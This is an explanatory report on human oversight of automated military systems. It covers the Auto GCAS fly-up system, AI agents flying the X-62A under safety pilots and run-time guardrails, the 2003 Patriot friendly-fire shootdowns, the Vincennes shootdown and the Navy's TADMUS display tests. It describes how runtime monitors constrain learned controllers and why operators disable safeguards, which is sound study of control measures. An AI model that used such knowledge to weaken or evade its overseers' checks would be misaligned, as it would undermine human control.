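The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, though the count is undated and may omit more recent saves. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, but in a case like the Arizona dive there is little doubt. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes of this kind. That figure started as a design goal and is not a success rate measured in service. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes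 the goal as preventing up to 98% of historical incidents.

Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. The calculation used earlier for the operator trials puts the failure rate below about one in 560 fly-ups with 95% confidence, provided the tests resembled real flying. Testers simulated every run and worked up to the dangerous ones, starting with a margin of at least four seconds and then cutting it to three, two and 1.5 seconds while a control room stood ready to call an abort.

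There is less evidence on nuisance fly-ups. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes a Lockheed designer who saw none on the final test flight, even when the aircraft was low enough to kick up desert dirt. But one flight cannot establish the rate in service. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers kept adjusting the path predictions and altitude buffers after 2010, partly to reduce nuisance fly-ups.

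ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), which reproduces Air Force slides from 2017, records "fierce resistance" to the idea from pilots at first, despite the lives at stake. Lyons and colleagues later interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the system was its ability to avoid false alarms. It also helped that pilots already knew the manoeuvre and that the head-up display gave notice of it. Two arrowheads on that display move towards each other as a recovery approaches and meet when the software is about to act. Pilots can see at once how close the aircraft is to the limit, whereas they would have to interpret a percentage.

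Skoog co-authored that study, and test pilots are not typical users. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) provides a better check because it used interviews with operational F-16 pilots during a year of field study. These pilots generally accepted the system but kept what the researchers considered a healthy scepticism. Some of their trust came from news of lives saved. Both studies also found a risk that pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would, which would reduce the safety gained from the system.

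### Machine-learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Its flights with AI grew out of a 2020 tournament held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that the winning program beat an expert human pilot. Developers then put AI agents on the X-62A. In 2023 the aircraft flew close-range combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. In May 2024 an AI agent flew Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

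Every test flight carries a human safety pilot who can take manual control, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis of planned flights with a neural-network controller, describes the preparation that supports this kind of override. The safety pilot's job was to watch the software. The engineers planned and simulated every scenario in advance and kept enough space between the aircraft for a pilot to recover if the software broke a limit.

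A pilot in combat would also have to manage weapons, sensors and other aircraft. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) identifies this division of attention as a key challenge for cockpits with autonomous systems. The X-62A's record is therefore weak evidence of how well a busy pilot would catch a mistake.

For the limits themselves, the most detailed evidence comes from five flights in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software that held the X-62A between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, behind a virtual fence, and between 0.2 and 4 g. Their method blends the two sources of command instead of switching between them:

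command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a level turn of 180 degrees. When the aircraft is far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the predicted margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1, until the backup has full control.

Test pilots tried to break the limits, in one case for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and behind the fence in all 14 tests. It exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the software's simplified model. When a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. If the software had taken over more forcefully, the aircraft would have bounced less, but the pilot would have had less control.

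A human piloted the September flights, so they did not show how a learned controller behaves when software keeps altering its commands. Its training may never have included that situation. In theory, the guarantee does not depend on who or what is flying, and *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied related limits to a neural-network pilot, though only in simulation.

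Work in 2026 came closer to combining the two. In April, the Test Pilot School ran a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS, which included safety rules to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits that users set. The school's announcement, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire), reports that the tests took place but not how well the rules worked.

A parallel programme, HAVE HEAT, gave an AI agent live data from an infrared sensor. The agent steered the X-62A through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company does not say how many intercepts were attempted or how often a safety pilot took over. The flights filled one of the gaps that an Air Force test pilot had listed in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025),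 the lack of real sensors. The same list included enemy interference and opponents who do not cooperate, and the announcements of the April flights mention neither. The agent also did not have to judge whether the T-38 was a proper target, because the testers had already chosen it.

### From terrain to targets

Auto GCAS works because its designers could express the danger in numbers. The aircraft measures its speed and position, gets the height of the ground from a map, and uses physics to predict its escape path. Whether a target is lawful depends on matters such as who is using a vehicle and who is nearby, and no formula turns these into a comparable boundary that a monitor could check.

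Engineers could train a second classifier to block strikes on anything that looks civilian. It might catch some errors, but it would not provide the same guarantee as ground-collision avoidance. That guarantee depends on a monitor and a model that engineers can trust, and a learned monitor would need as much testing as the software it supervised. People are also harder to model than terrain that stays where the map shows it, because people move and enemies disguise themselves.

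Some limits on the use of force do have the right form, however, because a simple program can check area, elapsed time and distance from a known site. The check is easier for software that recommends targets than for an aircraft, because the backup action is to withhold a recommendation rather than to change speed or course. A filter could enforce the limits on area and age already suggested for target lists. It could also remove every proposed target within a fixed distance of a site on a no-strike list, which records places that a force must not attack, such as hospitals. Updates to the model that recommends targets would not change how the filter works.

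The filter would protect only the sites on the list, at the coordinates given. A clinic too new to be listed would have no protection. Wider buffers would allow for errors in position but could rule out much of a city. In a city of 100 square kilometres with 100 protected sites, a 100-metre buffer around each site would rule out at most 3% of the area, and a 500-metre buffer up to 79%. Staff who found most of their proposals blocked would have a motive to disable the filter, just as false fly-ups give pilots a motive to disable collision avoidance.

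Two of Auto GCAS's design choices would need to change in a no-strike filter. Auto GCAS stays passive when a supporting subsystem fails, which makes sense because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft. A no-strike filter that could not load its list should instead block every proposal until someone fixes it. An off switch is also harder to justify in a no-strike filter. An F-16 pilot who turns off Auto GCAS is the person most likely to die as a result, but an officer who turned off a no-strike filter would put other people at risk, which is a good reason to require a more senior officer's approval and to keep a record each time.

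## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003: an override that crews did not use in time

Auto GCAS takes control from a pilot at the last moment. The roles are reversed in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, where software tracks and classifies objects in the sky, and in its fastest mode also fires, while soldiers watch for mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In both cases people had ways to prevent the shootdown, but nobody used them in time.

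A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and took part in the Army's review of the shootdowns.

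The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles, and the Army's early guidance told crews not to use the mode. That changed with ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and according to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent.

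Patriot performed well in 2003 at its main job, defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, found that crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of the 11 engagements by US crews were against friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the RAF's board of inquiry found. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a radio query to identify the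 object and received no reply. The object met every criterion for classification as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but they lead to different conclusions about the override. The less busy operator in the bus example needed 34 seconds before acting, which would fit within a minute but not within ten seconds.

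The crew could have overridden the system simply by holding fire. The board concluded that even a delay in firing would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was changing and the system would have reclassified it. The British summary does not name the operating mode, but it describes the crew choosing to launch, which fits semi-automatic mode better than automatic.

### The F/A-18

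After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second human check before any launch. Units left their software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to "ready". This added a human override without changing the software. But because the software was still in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers was now also an order to fire.

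Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying past Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the official summary by Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for a ballistic missile and told the battalion command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected the jet and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery's own position. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the track was a missile.

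The battalion's tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. When the interceptor's seeker switched on, it detected the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was killed.

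Central Command's summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which implies that somebody decided to fire. Hawley's version explains the shootdown better because it accounts for the standby procedure, but the physical evidence cannot show which version is right. Riggs (2004) reports in *Blue On Blue* that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but left before the shootdown, and his account of it relies on unnamed sources. They told him that an operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

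The last remaining override was the command to abort the missile in flight. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not using it, because the board judged that there had been enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone. Riggs's sources say that the screens showed the target destroyed within a few seconds of launch. To abort in time, someone would have had to reject the warning almost immediately, just after two batteries and a command centre had agreed on it.

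### Causes and the requirements that match them

The first cause of the Tornado's loss was the rule for recognising a missile. Patriot's software relied on an object's flight profile and other signs, such as the lack of an identification reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they also fitted a descending Tornado. The RAF board wanted much tighter criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Directive 3000.09 and the UN text now address such limits on autonomy by target type in general terms. Tighter criteria might let through a missile that Iraq had acquired secretly. They would probably not have saved White, whose aircraft appeared as the kind of missile Iraq was firing.

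The identification signals also failed. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ground station sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, so it could query only in the encrypted Mode 4. Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the transponder for the misidentification. The British board treated the transponder fault as one of several contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side.

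The directive's requirement for transparent feedback on system status would have addressed both faults. A cockpit light could have shown the pilot that the transponder had failed, and a notice on the Patriot screen could have shown the crew that half of the system's identification check was missing. Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have been enough, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

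The software also treated a missing transponder reply as evidence of a threat, although friendly transponders often failed to answer. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed Mode 4, the military's friend-or-foe identification mode, after it had performed poorly in many training exercises. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), former Pentagon testing chief Philip Coyle said joint tests had found communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. It would be safer to label an object that doesn't reply "unknown" until other evidence showed it to be hostile.

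The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked a wider view of the sky. The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The corresponding requirement is a second source of information and a rule for what a battery may do when it loses that source.

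The F/A-18 case complicates this remedy because the batteries and the command centre did exchange information, and it made them more certain of the same mistake. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT professor Postol proposes that two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same mode can generate a false missile track. If he is right, the second radar helped create the false track rather than independently confirming it. A requirement for cross-checking therefore has to specify a different kind of source, such as an airborne radar. The Defense Science Board found that the links and software needed to combine data from Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were "simply not there".

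Training made crews less likely to question what they saw. The RAF board found that the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. Hawley reports that operational tests had already exposed classification errors, but that this information did not reach the crews' training. According to Riggs, when false missiles began to appear on screens in Kuwait before the invasion, the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. The corresponding requirement is to test whether crews can pick out false tracks at wartime speed, then train them on whatever they miss.

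The last cause was the interface, which showed crews a missile symbol but kept the speed that might have contradicted it behind a tab. An uncertainty display could have put the contradictory data beside the symbol. Any confidence figure would have had to reflect how rare enemy missiles were. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. If the software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 1,000, it would have produced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a missile symbol would have been right 18% of the time. A confidence figure calibrated on a test range with mostly real missiles would have been far too high.

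The fatal confusion over "ready" needed a much simpler fix, a warning that making the launchers ready would start an automatic engagement. This warning would have met the directive's clause on distinguishing operators' actions from the system's, provided it also appeared at the command centre, where the director gave the order.

Hawley traces these causes to what he calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it. The Army general who asked for his review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about such problems in 1992, so he had a stake in this explanation, but the RAF board and the Defense Science Board independently reached similar findings about training and trust. He goes further than they do in doubting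 that better training would be enough. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for rare errors, and he considers it unreasonable to expect them to do so dependably.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships with similar automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Aegis with Patriot to show how an organisation can encourage or resist automation bias.

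| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an object manually | The operator weighs its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | The same |
| Identify an object automatically | Crews can separately switch on IFF queries in a set area, identification, and removal of false tracks | One automatic identification mode |
| Propose a target | The software alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire | The same |
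| Engage automatically | The software fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person stops it | The same |

The Army and Navy used these functions differently. An Army manual from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify an object, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's choices favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy's favoured human ones.

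Some Navy research supports the importance of training. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes more than ten years of work that the Navy did after the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy concluded that good decisions depend on a crew's awareness of the situation, which depends on deep technical and tactical expertise. Hawley and Mares infer that poorly skilled operators cannot supervise a system like Aegis effectively, however sophisticated their displays.

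Kahn and colleagues do not claim that organisation matters more than interface, and their comparison could not show it, because the two systems differ in design as well as doctrine. Aegis crews can automate one part of identification and keep another manual, and they have a function for removing false tracks. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence it. These design differences could explain some of the difference in how crews behaved.

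The evidence on Navy doctrine is also thin. The 1991 manual that warns about faulty IFF tells crews to send aircraft to inspect an object that doesn't reply, but if time is short, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this advice on the night of 23 March might well have fired at the Tornado. And a habit of relying on human judgment did not help on the Vincennes, where, according to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian but the crew misread the information under stress.

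The Aegis and Patriot systems also faced different conditions. Patriot crews in Iraq were waiting for ballistic missiles while thousands of friendly aircraft flew overhead. Nobody has compared how often Aegis and Patriot crews saw misleading tracks and how often they rejected them, so accident counts alone cannot show which service's crews were better at catching errors.

Two incidents within the Patriot force are a closer comparison, though both accounts come from Riggs's unnamed sources. About 100 miles south of the battery that fired on White, another crew saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown object to missile. That crew had more time, waited to examine the flight data despite orders to launch, and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire,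 but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

These crews belonged to the same service and used the same type of equipment. In the first case, the crew had extra time to check. In the second, a fatal error the day before had destroyed the crew's trust, although 15 simultaneous missiles were also easier to doubt than one. Riggs also reports hundreds of false tracks during the war. If that is correct, crews rejected the great majority of them, so blind trust is too simple an explanation for the two shootdowns.

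*Machine Failing* (2024) uses both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as cases and traces the problem to how armed forces buy and develop software. On this account, it is hard to rank organisation and interface as causes because the organisation produces the interface. Hawley describes the same process in Patriot's development. The Pentagon fixes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most evaluation until the design is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to correct a poor division of work between people and software.

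### Changes after 2003

The first change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule would have prevented both accidents if the Air Force had recognised the aircraft, but crews often cannot get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the war did not test the rule. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

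The Army later replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, an operator has to consent explicitly to each engagement, so making launchers "ready" can't by itself cause them to fire. The control doesn't help when an operator mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile.

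Other changes were meant to improve the information available to crews. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that better classified objects and matched tracks. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and an IFF check with each aircraft after take-off. The U.S. Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels.

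In 2006 the Army tested new software together with a larger command team, which was meant to give a fuller view of the sky. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had not reached the required standard in training, and the new software did not make up for their lack of skill. The test therefore does not show how well the software would have worked with skilled operators. According to Hawley, the Army's request to release the software mostly ignored these problems.

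After a later trial, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation found that Patriot had become too complex for soldiers trained only to the Army's standard. Hawley's team had demonstrated training based on repeated practice with difficult cases and expert feedback. Units got access to extra training equipment, but the Army did not reorganise its courses around the method, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. By 2017, Hawley wrote, errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

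Twenty-one years after the Patriot shootdowns, the US Navy made the same kind of mistake in combat with a different doctrine and a different system, Aegis. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down as it returned to its carrier from a refuelling mission. Both crew members ejected and survived. Another missile missed a second F/A-18 by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy's inquiry found several systemic failings.

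## The USS Vincennes and the US Navy's tests of displays for decisions under stress

On 3 July 1988, 36 years before the Gettysburg's mistake, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending to attack. The Navy then started a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which built a new display for ships' commanders and tested it on experienced officers under heavy workload.

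### Seven minutes

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

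| Time (GMT) | What the tapes recorded | What the crew did and reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a civilian transponder code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The captain's air-defence adviser reports an F-14 to headquarters; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
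| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | The ship repeats its radio warnings; the captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending and decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Two missiles launch and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

Only seven minutes and eight seconds passed between detection and impact. The captain, William Rogers, learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, but the speedboats still took up most of his attention. The ship was also turning at 30 knots to aim its working gun, so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

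Some of this pressure was avoidable. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, the Vincennes had followed the speedboats into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after one of them fired towards the ship's helicopter.

### What the displays showed and hid

The F-14 report began with awkward equipment. When an operator selected an aircraft and queried its transponder, the equipment accepted replies from a fixed area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. The identification supervisor did not move it from Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft was probably on the ground there, and its transponder probably replied with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

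The ship's computers never attached that code to the airliner, but a crew member typed "F-14" beside its symbol on the large screens in front of the captain. The screens didn't show that the label depended on one brief signal.

The large screens also could not show altitude. It appeared only as a number on small readouts at individual consoles, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, people had to remember an earlier number and compare. Rogers relied on his staff to read these numbers. His air-defence adviser had a readout directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

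The investigation offers two explanations for those reports. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a petty officer who was sure he was tracking an F-14 unconsciously made the data fit an attack. Alternatively, he may have read out the aircraft's decreasing range, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude.

Cox favours a third explanation, a mix-up over track numbers. The Vincennes first shared the airliner's track with other ships as number 4474, but the network then changed the number to 4131. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The report was correct, but by then the computer had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman.

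The investigation found that no two aircraft held the same number at the same time and ruled out a "crossover", but somebody could still have looked up the old number. The investigation's timeline shows that at 06:52 one operator selected 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The airliner's speed on the tapes never exceeded about 385 knots, yet the Vincennes later reported it as 445. That is close to the other aircraft's speed, which supports Cox's explanation. The altitude in the same report, 7,800 feet, probably has another source, because the investigators found that the wreckage fell through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

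Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

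The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he saw it climbing steadily with no sign of a fighter's radar, and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he assumed the Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his view. The comparison between the two ships is only partial, because the Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards it, so its captain had more attention to spare.

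Crowe wrote that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, whereas Kahn and colleagues credit it with identifying the airliner correctly. Aegis displayed a civilian code for the airliner, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes used that code too. The crew also had reason to expect a military aircraft, because US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges over the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

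Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens, find a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft, and study how stress affects crews. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### How experienced officers decide

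*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes TADMUS as a joint programme of Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando. The programme also responded to an earlier attack, in 1987, on the frigate USS Stark. The ship's captain had decided that an approaching Iraqi aircraft was harmless, and its attack killed members of his crew. A useful display therefore had to reduce two opposite errors, firing at a harmless aircraft and failing to fire at a dangerous one.

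Earlier decision aids were designed for a commander who would list the options, score each one against weighted criteria and choose the best. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, argue that this takes too long in air defence and is not how experts work. The paper instead uses the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of recognition-primed decisions, in which an experienced officer matches the features of a situation to a familiar type and recalls a typical response. If there is time, the officer imagines how the response would turn out and adjusts it, and considers another only if the first seems unworkable.

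When the facts conflict, people build a story that accounts for them. This part of the theory comes from research on jurors, who tend to choose the verdict that fits their story of the case.

Hutchins and colleagues cite an analysis of 183 decisions that command teams on Aegis cruisers made during 14 real incidents. In 103 of them, officers had to judge what was happening, and they did so by matching features about 87% of the time and by building a story the rest of the time. In the other 80, officers had to decide what to do, and they compared several options in only 5% of cases.

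The theory also helps to explain the Vincennes crew's error. The crew recognised a familiar pattern, a fighter supporting a surface attack, and gave too little weight to facts that did not fit it. A display that only sped up recognition might have made this error worse, so the designers also included a part that showed contrary evidence.

### The prototype display

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a six-part decision support system that the captain and the tactical action officer (the captain's deputy for fighting the ship) used alongside their normal screens.

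| Part | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | The selected aircraft's current height, speed, course and range, with clear labels, and the software's assessment of it as a threat or non-threat |
| Track history | Its past movements on a graph of height and range, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's own |
| Response manager | A bar for each planned action, from the earliest to the latest useful moment, with colours for actions already taken |
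| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares for readings that fit a typical threat, did not fit or were unknown |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for the current assessment, evidence against it, and the assumptions needed to accept it |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent aircraft and ships, the next action for each and the latest change in its behaviour |

The track history addressed the altitude problem. Suppose an aircraft was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and is at 10,000 now. With the old readouts, an officer checking several aircraft in turn had to remember the first number and subtract. The graph would show a line sloping down. A later version also put an arrow beside the altitude to show whether it was rising or falling.

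The basis for assessment display expressed uncertainty in words, without the percentages that many later systems use. For Flight 655, it might have listed the closing course and the unanswered warnings as evidence of a threat, and the steady climb, the civilian code and the absence of a fighter's radar signals as evidence against. To accept that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, the captain would have had to assume that its radar was off and that it carried weapons suitable for hitting a ship, and each assumption suggests something to check.

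Most of the display described the situation rather than telling officers what to do. The designers thought that officers given only an instruction to fire would have to work out the reasons for it before they could trust it, and officers in earlier trials had asked to see the raw data. The response manager was a partial exception because it prompted officers to take actions from the ship's standing orders.

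### How the researchers created stress

The researchers could not put participants in danger, so they created stress by overloading them with many aircraft that needed attention at once. The scenarios ran on a simulator with six consoles modelled on those of an Aegis cruiser. Some aircraft ignored radio warnings. Others flew between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, where both airliners and attackers might fly, or carried radars found on both.

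The rules of engagement added to the pressure by requiring crews to confirm that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before they warned it. Johnston, Paris and Smith note in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that a hostile aircraft would often be close enough to fire before then.

The first experiment measured performance without the new display. Six pairs of active-duty officers played the captain and the tactical action officer, while other Navy personnel filled four supporting roles. After about an hour and a half of training, each pair worked through four scenarios, each of which lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 important contacts.

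The pairs averaged 14 tactically significant errors (range 9 to 22), apparently per scenario. The researchers counted an error as significant if an officer lost track of the situation, failed to defend the ship from an aircraft within firing range, or broke the rules of engagement. On average, officers took only half of the actions the rules required. Some errors may have come from unfamiliar equipment, but others resembled the suspected slips on the Vincennes. Officers in these early tests confused track 7003 with track 7033 and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996, *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*).

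### What the display improved

Morrison and colleagues then tested the display with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with its normal screens and two with the new display added, in varied order so that practice would not favour either condition. At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. The researchers also scored the teams' actions against the rules of engagement and recorded what the teams said.

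With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks. They were significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They exchanged less sensor data by voice, presumably because they could read it themselves. Observers noted once a minute whether the officers were looking at the display, and found that they were 66% of the time. The officers rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7.

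By the late check, teams without the display identified the critical contacts about as well as teams with it. The display did not change how many aircraft teams warned or illuminated with fire-control radar, though some experts thought holding back could be the right choice. Teams with the display asked just as often as the others where an aircraft was on the map and whether it had responded to a warning, because the display did not show either.

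The officers disliked the coloured squares that compared an aircraft with typical threats, and the designers dropped them. The squares were meant to support feature matching, the method that officers use most, so this was a setback for the theory. The track history served the same purpose and was popular, so the designers evidently could not predict which display would help officers just from knowing how experts think.

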